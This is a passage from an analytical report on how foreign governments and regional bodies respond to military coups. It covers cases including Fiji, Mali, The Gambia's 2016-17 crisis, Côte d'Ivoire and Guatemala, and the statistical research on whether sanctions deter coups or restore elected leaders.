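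Fiji was under pressure for much longer and received far less support from a patron. Commodore Frank Bainimarama seized power in December 2006. Australia and New Zealand imposed travel bans, the European Union withheld aid for the sugar industry, and the Commonwealth suspended Fiji from its councils. Bainimarama promised an election by March 2009 and then refused to hold it. In response, the Pacific Islands Forum and the Commonwealth fully suspended Fiji that year. Meanwhile, China expanded its loans and aid, and Fijian soldiers continued to earn money on peacekeeping missions. Bainimarama held an election in September 2014 and won it with 59 per cent of the vote, after which the Commonwealth restored Fiji's full membership.

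### Why some juntas gave way quickly

In São Tomé, Burkina Faso and Mali, the coup-makers controlled only part of a divided or very weak army. Half of São Tomé's soldiers stayed out of the coup. Burkina Faso's guard was a single privileged regiment. In Mali, Sanogo's junior officers had overthrown their superiors, and paratroopers loyal to Touré tried to dislodge them five weeks later. By contrast, the armies of Honduras, Egypt and Fiji acted under their commanders, and many judges and politicians in Honduras and Egypt approved of the coups.

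The three juntas that yielded quickly also faced powerful neighbours willing to act within days, and none of them had a patron. Nigeria could plausibly have landed troops in São Tomé, and ECOWAS could close Mali's route to the sea. By contrast, nobody threatened to invade Egypt, and Australia and New Zealand ruled out military intervention in Fiji.

Even this small group of cases shows that a fast reversal requires neither a currency freeze nor an amnesty. São Tomé had its own currency, and Burkina Faso's coup-makers did not get an amnesty. A junta can also outlast the pressure without a rich patron, as Micheletti did, though he had only a short wait until the next election.

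The remaining explanations are much harder to separate, because all three fast cases combined a divided army, a neighbour with leverage and the lack of a patron. If outside threats persuaded undecided soldiers to stay loyal, the neighbours deserve much of the credit, but if those soldiers would have stayed loyal anyway, the neighbours were backing a side that was already winning. Burkina Faso fits the second explanation better. Mali gives more support to the first, because the threatened freeze would have reached the soldiers' own pay.

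Governments also choose where to apply pressure. ECOWAS leaders had more reason to threaten a captain who was losing a war than Gulf monarchs had to abandon a general they expected to win. Fast results may therefore partly reflect a coup's existing weakness, which foreign governments could see when they decided how hard to push. Measuring the effect of the pressure would require many more coups, including equally weak ones that outsiders ignored.

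## What statistical studies say about sanctions and coups

Case histories cannot show whether Mali's Captain Sanogo would have backed down in 2012 without the threat to his payroll. Political scientists have tried to address this problem by comparing hundreds of coups. They have asked whether rules deter coups, whether pressure leads to elections or shortens a junta's rule, and whether sanctions can themselves cause coups.

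### Do rules deter coups?

Souaré (2014), in *The African Union as a norm entrepreneur on military coups d’état*, counted 88 successful military coups in Africa between 1952 and 2012. Of these, 63 happened before 1990 and 10 after July 2000, when African leaders adopted the Lomé Declaration. That leaves 15 for the years in between.

| Period | Successful coups | Coups a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
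| 1952 to 1989 | 63 | 1.7 |
| 1990 to mid-2000 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Mid-2000 to 2012 | 10 | 0.8 |

Souaré credits the African Union's policy for the decline in coups, with help from regional organisations, foreign partners and other factors. The table seems to support this only if the count includes the 1950s, when much of Africa was still under colonial rule and had no government of its own to overthrow. On that count, the larger drop came after Lomé and not with the end of the Cold War. Starting in 1960 would put the early rate at about two a year and make the two drops about the same size.

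Coup attempts are a better test of deterrence than successful coups, because penalties are meant to keep officers from trying. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (Chin and Kirkpatrick, 2023) counts between 37 and 44 attempts in Africa in each decade from the 1960s to the 1990s, then 23 in the 2000s and 21 in the 2010s. Officers tried about as often in the 1990s as before, even though the Cold War had ended and donors had begun to attach conditions to aid. The number of attempts fell by almost half only in the 2000s, when the African Union began suspending states.

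Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016), in *Combating Coups d’état in Africa, 1950–2014*, tested whether coups became rarer once the African Union's penalties were in place, allowing for other influences such as the number of democracies nearby. They found a meaningful decline, larger than the one that followed the end of the Cold War. The decline was no smaller in countries where they expected the Union to have little leverage.

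They take this last result as good news for the Union, but it could also weaken the case that sanctions deter coups. If officers hold back because they fear sanctions, coups should decline most where sanctions would hurt most. An equal decline everywhere suggests either that officers care about recognition itself, which every junta can lose, or that something else was also changing across the continent. Comparing periods cannot show which explanation is right.

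Chin and Kirkpatrick find that coups in the Americas and the Middle East have also fallen from their Cold War peaks and remain rare. The Americas have an anti-coup rule, but the Middle East has nothing like the African Union's, so the decline there is another reason for caution about crediting such rules with reducing coups.

Economic change is another possible cause, since many African economies grew faster in the 2000s than in the 1990s. *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov 2011), a draft paper, used worldwide data to estimate what made a successful coup more or less likely between 1991 and 2001. Richer countries had fewer coups. Neither economic growth nor dependence on Western aid made a measurable difference, although governments that depend on aid have more to lose from a cutoff. Having an elected government gave the clearest protection, cutting the odds of a coup by more than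 80 per cent. Part of the decline in Africa may therefore come from the spread of elections, which donors and regional organisations had also encouraged.

The share of African states with a coup attempt in the previous two years fell from nearly 30 per cent at its 1960s peak to less than 2 per cent in 2018. The decline ended in 2020, and by Chin and Kirkpatrick's count, African soldiers attempted 11 coups between August 2020 and November 2022, seven of which succeeded. By the end of 2022 the share was 13 per cent. The countries affected were disproportionately poor and had a recent history of coups, but the same was true of many African countries when coups were rare, so these factors help explain where the new coups happened better than their timing.

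The African Union's rules had not changed, and it was still suspending most states after coups. If the rules caused the earlier decline in coups, either officers must have stopped fearing them or the motives for a coup must have grown strong enough to outweigh them. Powell, Lasley and Schiel's data end in 2014, so they could not test either possibility.

Coups are also so rare that small coding differences change whether a period counts as free of coup attempts. ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation, reports that researchers noted in September 2017 that Africa had gone two years without an attempted coup. Chin and Kirkpatrick name 2007 and 2018 as the first years in over half a century without one, so their data must include an attempt in 2016.

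### Does pressure bring elections?

Marinov and Goemans (2014) studied what coup leaders do after they win in *Coups and Democracy*. They found that most successful coups before 1991 installed durable rulers, while most later ones were followed by competitive elections. According to *Electoral Reversals*, a draft of the same paper, elections followed within five years in 25 per cent of 167 coups between 1960 and 1990, and in 74 per cent of 43 coups between 1991 and 2004.

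They explain the change with a model in which a plotter chooses whether to attempt a coup and, if it succeeds, whether to hold an election. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Leaving the present government in place is worth *s* to him. A coup succeeds with probability α, and a failed coup is worth 0 to him. After a success, he can call an election or try to rule without one. The election is worth *m*, which depends on how much he likes the policies voters choose. If he rules without one, he stays in power with probability β, which is worth 1, and otherwise loses power, which is worth 0.

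At the last decision in the model, a successful coup leader rules without an election if β is at least as large as *m*. Success is therefore worth the larger of β and *m*, called *V*, and the plotter attempts the coup if α*V* is at least *s*. Goemans and Marinov assume that outsiders can rarely act fast enough to change α, because a seizure may be over in hours. Outsiders can lower β, because a new junta needs money and recognition for months while it consolidates.

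Suppose, with invented numbers, that two officers each have a 0.6 chance of success and value an election at 0.5. One despises the present government (*s* = 0.2), while the other finds it tolerable (*s* = 0.4).

| Outside pressure | β | *V* | α*V* | Officer who despises the government | Officer who tolerates it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.48 | Coup, no election | Coup, no election |
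| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | Coup, no election | No coup |
| Strong | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.30 | Coup, then an election | No coup |

Moderate pressure deters one officer but brings no elections, so a study only of what juntas do would miss its effect. Strong pressure also makes the other officer prefer to hold an election once in power. More pressure than that has no further effect, because he already prefers an election and *V* cannot fall below 0.5. In this model, pressure cannot deter an officer who would be happy to remove the president and let voters choose the next one.

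The model also assumes that the coup leader cannot control the election. If he can stand and arrange to win, an election might be worth 0.75 to him instead of 0.5. Then α*V* rises to 0.45 even under strong pressure, and both officers attempt the coup. Demanding an election therefore deters coups much less unless coup-makers are banned from standing, as they are under African Union rules.

Goemans and Marinov used dependence on Western aid as a stand-in for pressure. They estimated the chance that a country that had not held a competitive election since its coup would hold one in a given year. Before 1991, aid dependence made no difference. Between 1991 and 2001, the yearly chance was 12 per cent in countries with little aid and 30 per cent in highly dependent ones. If those chances stayed constant, an election would follow within five years in about 47 per cent of the first group and 83 per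 cent of the second.

The real gap is probably smaller, because Goemans and Marinov compared countries two standard deviations below average aid dependence with countries two standard deviations above it. In their full sample, aid averaged 9.3 per cent of national income with a standard deviation of 12.8 points, so a country at the low end would be receiving negative aid. The post-1991 estimate also uses only 301 country-years from 46 countries.

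Still, if aid-dependent countries simply tended to hold elections sooner, they should have done so during the Cold War as well as after it. The aid figures also fit the argument. Western aid did not change on average after coups before 1991, but it fell by 20 per cent after later ones, and countries that held elections had a better chance of recovering it. In 1999 Major Daouda Malam Wanké, who had led a coup in Niger, promised the European Union early elections and asked it for aid, which paid for about 80 per cent of the state's operating budget.

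Other results suggest acting early and using pressure beyond aid. The longer a coup-installed government had lasted, the less likely an election became. Former French colonies moved to elections faster after 1991, which Goemans and Marinov attribute partly to economic conditions set by France and possibly to the threat of French force. They ended this analysis in 2001 to exclude the effects of the September 11 attacks and of China's growing presence in poor countries. That makes the estimate cleaner but less useful for predicting how a junta with other sources of money would act today.

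### What the elections were worth

The political scientist Oisín Tansey has replied that elections after coups seldom brought lasting democracy. An election can count as competitive under Goemans and Marinov's definition without bringing lasting democracy, because the definition requires only that opposition is legal, several parties can run and the leader's office is at stake. Fiji's 2014 election, which the coup leader won, met these conditions.

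Their draft also reports that international observers judged 82 per cent of the monitored elections after post-1990 coups free and fair, and that the coup leader was out of power after 76 per cent of the elections with available data. Combining the share of elections that left the leader out of power with the share of coups that led to elections gives a rough estimate of how many coups ended this way. About 56 per cent of coups after 1990 led within five years to an election that left the coup leader out of power, compared with about 20 per cent before. Both figures are approximate because the two shares come from slightly different sets of elections. They also overstate reversals, since another officer may have removed the coup leader first, or his allies may have kept power.

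Three of the favourable examples support Tansey. Soldiers handed power to elected governments after coups in Mali in 1991, Niger in 1999 and Guinea-Bissau in 2003, but soldiers later overthrew governments in all three countries. Mali's election still achieved something, because it began two decades of civilian government before the next coup in 2012. Tansey's objection is stronger against the idea that a coup can be good for democracy than against the narrower claim that donors can push a junta into holding a vote.

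### Does pressure shorten a junta's rule?

*Even Generals Need Friends* (Thyne, Powell and colleagues, 2018) tested whether coup leaders lost power sooner when foreign governments, international organisations and domestic groups reacted with hostility. It measured these reactions using events data, a coded record of reported actions and statements. The paper found that international reactions had a "profound influence" on how long leaders lasted, especially when they came from strong actors. It also found tentative evidence that individual states mattered most during the Cold War and international organisations afterwards.

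The finding about organisations fits the growth of regional rules, but it does not show that any particular suspension or embargo removed a junta. Governments may press weak juntas hardest, as the contrast between Mali and Egypt suggested. In an invented example, a weak junta has a 60 per cent chance of falling within a year and a strong one 10 per cent, whatever foreign governments do. If governments condemn eight weak juntas and two strong ones, and accept two weak ones and eight strong ones, then on average five of the ten condemned juntas will fall within the year, compared with two of the ten accepted ones. Condemnation would appear to more than double the risk of falling, even though it had no effect.

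The length of a junta's rule is also a poor guide to who replaces it. In Burkina Faso, officers seized power in January 2022 and another group of officers ousted them that September. The first junta counts as short-lived in duration data, but the country remained under military rule. Condemnation could also make a junta harsher, because officers who have already lost aid and recognition have less to lose by jailing their opponents.

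### Can sanctions cause coups?

Sanctions reduce the money a ruler has for paying soldiers and rewarding allies, which may encourage some of them to turn on him. But sanctions can also rally people behind him, or enrich local producers by shutting out foreign competitors, and those producers may then support him. Langer (2024), in *Western Sanctions and Coups d’État*, examined which effect is stronger. The study covers 156 countries from 1972 to 2013, or 5,219 country-years, 1,057 of them under sanctions. It includes 183 coup attempts, of which 86 succeeded. Attempts occurred in about 3.5 per cent of country-years.

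Langer estimated how sanctions imposed by the United States or European Union countries changed the chance of a coup in the following year, allowing for differences between regions and between years. The political controls were the level of democracy, respect for human rights, and armed conflict.

| Countries and years | All coups (percentage points) | Successful coups (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
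| 1972–2013, without political controls | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| 1972–2013, with political controls | +0.4 (not significant) | +1.1 (weakly significant) |
| 1972–1991, with political controls | −2.7 (not significant) | −1.4 (not significant) |
| 1992–2013, with political controls | +1.7 | +2.1 |
| 1992–2013, democracies excluded | +3.6 | +4.1 |

Over the whole period, the link between sanctions and coups in general disappears once the model includes political conditions. The link is clear only after the Cold War, and even then the estimated increase of 1.7 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 3.3. The estimate is larger outside democracies, at roughly one additional coup for every 28 country-years under sanctions. Leaving out personalist regimes, where power rests on one ruler and a narrow circle of clients, reduces the post-Cold War estimate to 1.0 point, which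 could be due to chance. In a separate test on the whole period, the risk of a coup rose by 4.2 points at first, but this increase then shrank by about 0.7 points a year and so would disappear after about six years.

These sanctions had many purposes, from counterterrorism to ending wars, and most of the countries sanctioned had not just had a coup. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether sanctions against a new junta provoke another coup. Much of the full-period effect on successful coups comes from sanctions meant to promote democracy or resolve a conflict, and the effect disappears when Langer leaves out either group. United Nations sanctions showed no significant effect, but only five coups in the data followed them.

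Langer checked that coups were not already becoming more common in the years before sanctions began, and got similar results with methods designed for rare events. A second coup dataset gave even larger effects. The timing of the controls for political conditions is a harder problem to fix. Langer measures these conditions in the same year as the coup, so a coup in March can lower the democracy score that is supposed to help explain it. Estimates that include these controls may therefore be too high or too low.

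If the effect is real, it could partly explain Thyne and colleagues' result, because hostile reactions may shorten a junta's rule by encouraging rival officers. It could also help deter a first coup, since a colonel who expects sanctions to turn his subordinates against him has less to gain from taking power.

### Why the visible cases mislead

The Africa Center's *Combating Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1950–2014*, a summary of Powell, Lasley and Schiel's article, suggests that regional penalties have "possibly deterred many more" coups than they stopped. That may be true, but a list of coups cannot confirm it because it leaves out plans that officers dropped.

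The same problem continues after a coup begins. When plotters yield to a threat within days, datasets usually record a failed coup. Governments impose long sanctions mainly on juntas that heard the threat and decided they could bear it. Studies of imposed sanctions therefore tend to underestimate what threats achieve. Studies that compare condemned juntas with accepted ones may overestimate the effect of condemnation, because governments prefer to confront weak opponents. These biases need not cancel out, and nobody knows how large they are.

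Goemans and Marinov describe a related problem, which is that a weak state is easier both to seize and to hold without an election, so coups are most common where elections are least likely to follow. Average income per head was $1,404 in the post-coup countries they studied, compared with $5,235 in all countries. So few of the post-coup countries were prosperous that they could not reliably test whether wealth makes a junta more willing to hold an election. Their test of aid dependence is less vulnerable to this problem because aid dependence did not predict where coups happened in their data.

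None of these studies measures how often each kind of response restores the president whom soldiers removed. Souaré counts coups, as do Powell, Lasley and Schiel. Marinov and Goemans measure how soon elections follow a coup, and Thyne and colleagues measure how soon the coup leader leaves power. A junta is defeated whether an election is held three years later or the president returns after a week, but restoring the president within a week requires much faster pressure and may require a different kind.

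Measuring restoration would require a list of coup attempts, including those that collapsed within days, with each threat and penalty dated separately. Even then, there would be few cases. Suppose embargoes restored the president in three of eight cases and suspension alone in one of eight. If the two were equally effective, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in favour of embargoes more than a quarter of the time. Real cases are even harder to compare, because governments usually suspend, threaten, mediate and cut off money in the same few weeks.

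## 2016 to 2017: how West African states removed Yahya Jammeh from The Gambia

The crisis in The Gambia is easier to analyse than most because neighbouring states increased pressure in steps over the six weeks before a date set by the constitution. Yahya Jammeh had taken power in a military coup in 1994. On 1 December 2016 he lost a presidential election to Adama Barrow, a property developer who stood for an opposition coalition.

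### From concession to exile

Jammeh conceded on 2 December and congratulated Barrow, but a week later he rejected the result on television. In between, the electoral commission had corrected its figures, which narrowed Barrow's lead but left him the winner. The chair of Barrow's coalition had also said that Jammeh would face prosecution within a year and that the new government would try to recover his assets. This may also have alarmed Jammeh's security chiefs, some of whom could expect trials of their own.

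| Date | In The Gambia | Abroad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9–10 December | Jammeh rejects the result and troops deploy in Banjul, the capital. | The African Union and the Security Council tell him to respect the vote. |
| 13 December | Security forces occupy the electoral commission. | The presidents of Liberia, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Ghana visit Banjul and leave without an agreement. |
| 17–23 December | Jammeh insists on a ruling from the Supreme Court. | ECOWAS promises to enforce the result, then sets 19 January as the deadline for sending troops. |
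| 13 January | A second mediation visit fails. | The African Union gives notice that it will stop recognising Jammeh on 19 January. |
| 17–18 January | Jammeh declares an emergency and parliament extends his term by three months. | Senegalese troops move to the border. |
| 19 January | The navy declares for Barrow. | Barrow takes the oath in Dakar, the Security Council adopts Resolution 2337, and troops cross the border, then halt. |
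| 20 January | The army chief pledges allegiance to Barrow. | ECOWAS sets an ultimatum for noon and extends it to 4 p.m. |
| 21 January | Jammeh announces that he is stepping down and flies out. | ECOWAS, the African Union and the UN publish the terms of his departure. |

The West African leaders who met in Abuja on 17 December offered Jammeh no transition and no share of power. Senegal forwarded their communiqué to the Security Council in *Letter dated 18 December 2016 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (Ciss, 2016). They named Nigeria's president, Muhammadu Buhari, as mediator, alongside John Mahama of Ghana, who had just lost an election and accepted defeat. They also promised to take "all necessary actions" to enforce the result and to attend Barrow's inauguration on 19 January. Settling for less after making that commitment publicly would have embarrassed them.

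Jammeh responded that he would leave office only if the Supreme Court upheld the result, but the court had not sat since May 2015 because it lacked judges. The foreign judges he had appointed could not hear the case until May 2017 at the earliest. His term ended in January, so mediators could treat the proposal as a request for extra months in power.

On 13 January the African Union announced that it would stop recognising Jammeh as president on 19 January, and it reminded the security forces of their duty to serve the elected authorities. Officers therefore had a date after which Jammeh's orders would be those of a private citizen. The African Union withdrew recognition only from Jammeh and did not suspend The Gambia, which would have penalised the state that Barrow was about to lead.

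Barrow had moved to Senegal for his safety and took the oath in the Gambian embassy in Dakar. Troops entered The Gambia within hours, clashed briefly with Jammeh's supporters near his home village of Kanilai, and stopped to allow a last round of talks. Jammeh let both deadlines pass on 20 January while the presidents of Guinea and Mauritania negotiated with him. He announced his departure early the next morning. Nobody reported any deaths during the entry, but the Senegalese government estimated that about 45,000 people had fled to Senegal by then.

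### Why the threat was believable

ECOWAS said it would send 7,000 troops against Gambian armed forces of about 2,500. La Voce di New York (2017) reported that soldiers from Senegal, Nigeria, Ghana, Togo and Mali had gathered at the border by the time of the oath. Nigeria also sent aircraft and a warship. Jammeh could see the forces threatening him, which many earlier coup-makers could not.

The Gambia is a narrow strip along a river, about 50 kilometres across at its widest, and Senegal surrounds it except on the Atlantic coast. An invading army could reach Banjul quickly, and Jammeh had no friendly border to bring supplies across. Senegal also had its own reason to act, because separatist rebels in Casamance, the Senegalese region south of The Gambia, had ties to Jammeh. ECOWAS had none of these advantages when it later threatened Niger, which is about a hundred times larger.

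Defections reduced the losses Senegal could expect from intervening, which made its threat more credible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Senegal's government values Jammeh's removal at 10, and that its losses from entering The Gambia would be 4 if the Gambian army stood aside and 24 if the army fought. If the chance of a fight is one half, the expected loss is 14, and a sensible government would not invade, so its threat would be a bluff. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is 6, and invading is worthwhile. The break-even point is a 30 per cent chance of resistance. Anyone in Banjul could roughly work this out, so each defection gave the next official more reason to leave.

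Civilian officials abandoned Jammeh first. On 20 December, twelve Gambian ambassadors called on him to step down, and by 18 January eight cabinet members, including the vice president, had resigned. The resignations made his government look temporary, but none of those who left commanded troops.

The armed forces changed sides later. At New Year the army chief, Ousman Badjie, affirmed the "unflinching loyalty" of his forces to Jammeh. On 18 January, as Senegalese troops took up positions at the border, he reportedly said that his men would not fight them. The navy declared for Barrow the next day, and Badjie did so on 20 January, when foreign soldiers were already in the country. The foreign troops arrived before the commanders changed sides, which is better evidence that the threat influenced them than there is for Burkina Faso in 2015. The regular army there had marched before outsiders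 hardened their position, so outside pressure may have counted for little. But some Gambian soldiers had probably never been willing to fight for a defeated president, and the deadline let them say so safely.

ECOWAS did not impose a trade embargo or cut off the treasury. There was no time for such measures to affect Jammeh, and Gambians were spared shortages like those in Haiti.

### Did ECOWAS have the right to send troops?

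The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other, but a state may send troops in self-defence, with the Security Council's authorisation, or at the request of the other state's government. Under Article 53 of the Charter, regional organisations also need the Council's authorisation for "enforcement action". Nobody had attacked Senegal, so ECOWAS had to rely on the Council's authorisation or a request from The Gambia's government.

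Senegal tried to get the UN Security Council to authorise force. According to iNFOnews' *UN adopts resolution backing Gambia’s new President Barrow*, Senegal's draft referred to ECOWAS using "all necessary measures", which is how UN diplomats describe military force. A last-minute revision changed the wording. In the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2337* (2017), all 15 members expressed full support for the ECOWAS commitment to ensure respect for the election result "by political means first". The word "first" implies that other means might follow, but the members did not invoke Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the usual basis for authorising force.

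UN Security Council authorisation is a weak defence of the intervention, because three of the Council's 15 members disputed it in the debate recorded in *Peace consolidation in West Africa* (2017). Uruguay's delegate said that authorisation "must be express, affirmative and prior" and that the resolution contained none. Bolivia's delegate said that endorsing force would take a separate resolution, and he doubted that the crisis even threatened international peace. Egypt's delegate also denied that the text endorsed automatic enforcement.

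Barrow's consent is a better legal basis for the intervention. The Council did not authorise force, but it endorsed the decisions of ECOWAS and the African Union to recognise Barrow as president, and a president can invite foreign troops. Senegal's delegate told the Council that Barrow had appealed that day to both organisations and the UN to help ensure respect for the will of Gambians. The appeal, as the delegate reported it, did not mention soldiers, but foreign troops were waiting at the border to act on it.

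Lawyers disagree about whether someone in Barrow's position could give valid consent to intervention. On the traditional view, the government that controls the territory speaks for the state, and Barrow controlled none of The Gambia when he took the oath. Aristide and Kabbah had also given consent from exile, but both had governed their countries first. Supporters of the traditional view fear that a foreign power could recognise a politician it likes and then accept his invitation. The Soviet Union did much the same in Afghanistan in 1979, when it installed Babrak Karmal and claimed that the Afghan government had asked for its troops.

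Defenders of the intervention reply that the control test protects usurpers, because anyone who holds the capital by force could block his own removal. They also note that recognition of Barrow was nearly universal and came from organisations with no preferred candidate to install. Jammeh had accepted the result. These facts distinguish The Gambia from Afghanistan, but they also make it a narrow precedent. The same argument would be much weaker after a disputed count or in a country whose patron sits on the Security Council.

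Another difficulty is that when ECOWAS announced on 23 December that it would send troops, Jammeh was still the lawful president and Barrow could not yet invite them. The Charter bans threatening force as well as using it. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that a threat is unlawful if the force threatened would be unlawful. On that reasoning, a warning about what would happen after 19 January was as lawful as the operation that followed, so its legality also depends on Barrow's consent.

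ECOWAS could also cite its 1999 protocol on conflict prevention to argue that The Gambia, as a member, had agreed to intervention in advance. Critics answer that the UN Charter overrides other treaties, and that a regional agreement cannot replace the Security Council's approval required under Article 53. The protocol's clause on overthrown governments also fits the facts poorly, because Jammeh had kept an elected president from taking office rather than removing a sitting one.

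The African Union was less cautious than the UN Security Council. On 20 January, its Peace and Security Council's *The 654th meeting of the AU Peace and Security Council* (2017) backed the ECOWAS decisions again, "including the consideration to use all necessary means". The next day, the UN joined a declaration under which ECOWAS would halt its military operations in return for Jammeh's exit. The UN had accepted the benefits of an operation it never authorised, as it had in Sierra Leone in 1998. Benin in 2025 was an easier case because the president who asked for Nigerian help was still in office.

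### Côte d'Ivoire and Guatemala: which conditions were necessary?

The Gambian operation had almost every advantage: a clear election winner, united neighbours, a weak opposing army, easy terrain and a fixed date. Comparing it with two other attempts to keep an election winner out of office helps show which of these advantages mattered.

In Côte d'Ivoire, the electoral commission declared Alassane Ouattara the winner of the November 2010 presidential run-off. The Constitutional Council, which President Laurent Gbagbo's allies controlled, threw out votes from the north and declared Gbagbo re-elected. The UN mission, which had a mandate to certify the election, confirmed Ouattara's victory. ECOWAS and the African Union suspended the country within two weeks.

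Ouattara's supporters abroad then tried to bankrupt Gbagbo. The regional central bank transferred signing authority to Ouattara, who also called for a halt to cocoa exports. The European Union barred its companies from dealing with the main ports. Gbagbo seized the bank's local branches, which let him keep paying his soldiers for a time. ECOWAS had threatened "legitimate force" in December, but Gbagbo had good reason to discount the threat because Ghana declined to send troops, Nigeria was preparing for its own elections, and no invasion force assembled.

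Former rebels who had held the north since 2002 advanced on Abidjan, the main city, in late March 2011. UN and French helicopters attacked Gbagbo's heavy weapons under a mandate to protect civilians, and Ouattara's forces captured him on 11 April. About 3,000 people died in the crisis. The financial blockade may have weakened Gbagbo's army, which collapsed quickly outside Abidjan, but four months of sanctions had not persuaded him to leave.

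Guatemala's crisis took place mostly in offices and courtrooms. Bernardo Arévalo, an anti-corruption candidate, won the presidential run-off in August 2023 by more than 20 percentage points. Prosecutors under the attorney general, Consuelo Porras, had his party suspended, seized ballot records and in December claimed that the election was void. Arévalo called their actions a slow-motion coup. Indigenous organisations blocked roads across the country and protested outside the prosecutors' headquarters for more than three months.

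The OAS condemned the prosecutors, and on 11 December the United States announced visa restrictions on nearly 300 Guatemalans, including about 100 of the 160 members of Congress. Three days later the Constitutional Court ordered Congress to guarantee the inauguration. On 14 January 2024, legislators still delayed the ceremony for hours while foreign delegations waited and publicly demanded that they proceed. Arévalo took the oath shortly after midnight.

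| | The Gambia | Côte d'Ivoire | Guatemala |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who tried to block the winner | The defeated president | The defeated president | Prosecutors and allied politicians |
| The army | Refused to fight | Important units fought | Stayed out |
| Threat of invasion | Troops at the border | Words only | None |
| Main penalties | Loss of recognition | Financial cutoff, trade limits, personal sanctions | Visa bans |
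| Delay to effective handover | Two days | About four months | Hours |

A credible invasion threat was evidently not necessary in Guatemala, where the people blocking the winner did not command the army. Many of them also had reasons to want access to the United States, which visa bans threatened. The effect of the bans is harder to judge, because protesters had been in the streets since October and the court had its own authority to protect. The rapid sequence of events in December suggests that the bans helped.

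Economic sanctions were not necessary in The Gambia or Guatemala, and they were not enough in Côte d'Ivoire. In all three countries, the election winner had outside recognition. That recognition may be necessary, because without it there is nobody to install in office, but Ouattara had it for four months without gaining control. Which side the army chose best distinguishes the peaceful handovers from the violent one. Foreign troops helped change the army's choice in The Gambia, while in Guatemala nobody had to change it.

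All three winners eventually took office, so these cases show more about what it took to succeed than about why such efforts fail. In Venezuela, the effort failed. The opposition published tally sheets showing that it had won the 2024 presidential election, and several governments recognised its candidate as the winner, but Nicolás Maduro had the army behind him and began a new term the following January.

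### The price of the settlement

Jammeh had let two ultimatums expire without being attacked, and he left on generous terms. The *Joint Declaration by the ECOWAS, the AU and the UN*, published by the UN's regional office, UNOWAS, praised his "statesmanship" and described his departure as temporary. The three organisations promised to work with the Gambian government to protect his rights, safety and lawful property, and to ensure that he could return "at any time of his choosing".

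They also promised to protect any country hosting Jammeh from pressure and sanctions. That promise is hard to reconcile with the ban on sanctuary in the African Union's 2007 Charter. They presumably judged that he would not leave if his host could later hand him over.

Whether Jammeh received immunity is disputed. TheNewsGuru's *ECOWAS, AU, UN guarantee immunity for Jammeh* describes the declaration as granting it, but the word "immunity" does not appear in the text. The organisations referred only to rights Jammeh already had under Gambian law, and they promised to work with Barrow's government, which they could not bind. By referring to "lawfully" held property, they also left room to recover what he had stolen. The wording was probably vague on purpose, so that Jammeh could read it as a promise of safety and Barrow could still put him on trial.

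That vagueness has given Jammeh a grievance. In January 2025 he announced that he was taking back the leadership of his party, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Gambie : Yahya Jammeh prévoit son retour malgré les accusations* (2025). Later that year, in a speech relayed to Kanilai over WhatsApp, he told supporters that he would return in November. He claimed that a memorandum signed in 2017 guaranteed his return, according to Bojang's *The Gambia faces reckoning as exiled former president Jammeh vows November return*. Reed Brody, a lawyer who works with Jammeh's victims, said the claim had no legal or diplomatic basis. A former ECOWAS consultant told Bojang that there had been a political understanding about exile but no legal guarantee of return.

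The Point (2026), a Gambian newspaper, also maintains that neither the government nor the organisations signed any concrete agreement on his return. That may be true of the memorandum, but the published declaration comes closer to Jammeh's claim than these denials suggest. In it, the three organisations said they would work to keep him free to return, though not that he could do so without facing arrest.

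Jammeh was still in Equatorial Guinea after November 2025. He has never stood trial, partly because Equatorial Guinea refuses to extradite him, according to taz's *Wahlkampf in Gambia*. A truth commission investigated his rule until 2021, but a special prosecutor for a planned tribunal was appointed only in May 2026. Some suspects have died in the meantime. A trial would give the victims the justice that the settlement postponed, but it would also give future defeated presidents a reason to demand firmer guarantees before leaving.

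Barrow's record makes the restoration a less clear success. Head Topics' *Gambia's Barrow seeks third term in Saturday presidential vote* describes a freer press and steady growth, but also a promised three-year transition that lasted a decade. The Gambia still has no presidential term limit, and Barrow sought a third term in the December 2026 election with the backing of Jammeh's old party.

About 2,500 foreign troops were in the country when Barrow came home on 26 January 2017, and he asked them to stay for six months. ECOWAS extended the mission repeatedly, and its soldiers were still there in June 2025. They protected Barrow, who could not be sure of the loyalty of an army that had served Jammeh for 22 years. But in June 2017 Senegalese soldiers fired on protesters in Kanilai and killed one. Polls have since found that more than half of Gambians want the force to leave.

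## 2020 to 2024: why pressure failed in Mali and Niger

Between August 2020 and August 2023, soldiers carried out eight successful coups in six African countries. Other governments and regional organisations maintained some penalty against all six countries but reversed none of the coups. ECOWAS imposed far heavier economic sanctions on Mali and Niger than it had needed in The Gambia.

| Coup | Main penalties | Outcome |
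| --- | --- | --- |
| Mali, August 2020 and May 2021 | African Union and ECOWAS suspension; closed borders in 2020; an embargo from January to July 2022 | The leader of both coups stays in power. |
| Guinea, September 2021 | African Union and ECOWAS suspension; travel bans and asset freezes | The coup leader wins an election in 2025. |
| Sudan, October 2021 | African Union suspension; pauses in American and World Bank aid | The two ruling generals go to war with each other in April 2023. |
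| Burkina Faso, January and September 2022 | African Union and ECOWAS suspension; American aid restrictions | A second group of officers ousts the first, and military rule continues. |
| Niger, July 2023 | African Union suspension; a near-total ECOWAS embargo; a threat of force | The coup leader stays in power. |
| Gabon, August 2023 | Suspension by the African Union and the Central African bloc; a partial pause in American aid | The coup leader wins an election in 2025. |

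Sudan came closest to a restoration. The generals let the prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok, return to office four weeks after the coup, but they kept control and he resigned in January 2022.

Coup leaders used to give up power much sooner. Between 2002 and 2020, they transferred it after a median of 22 days, according to research by Powell and Hammou cited in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026).

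### Mali: an embargo in exchange for an election date

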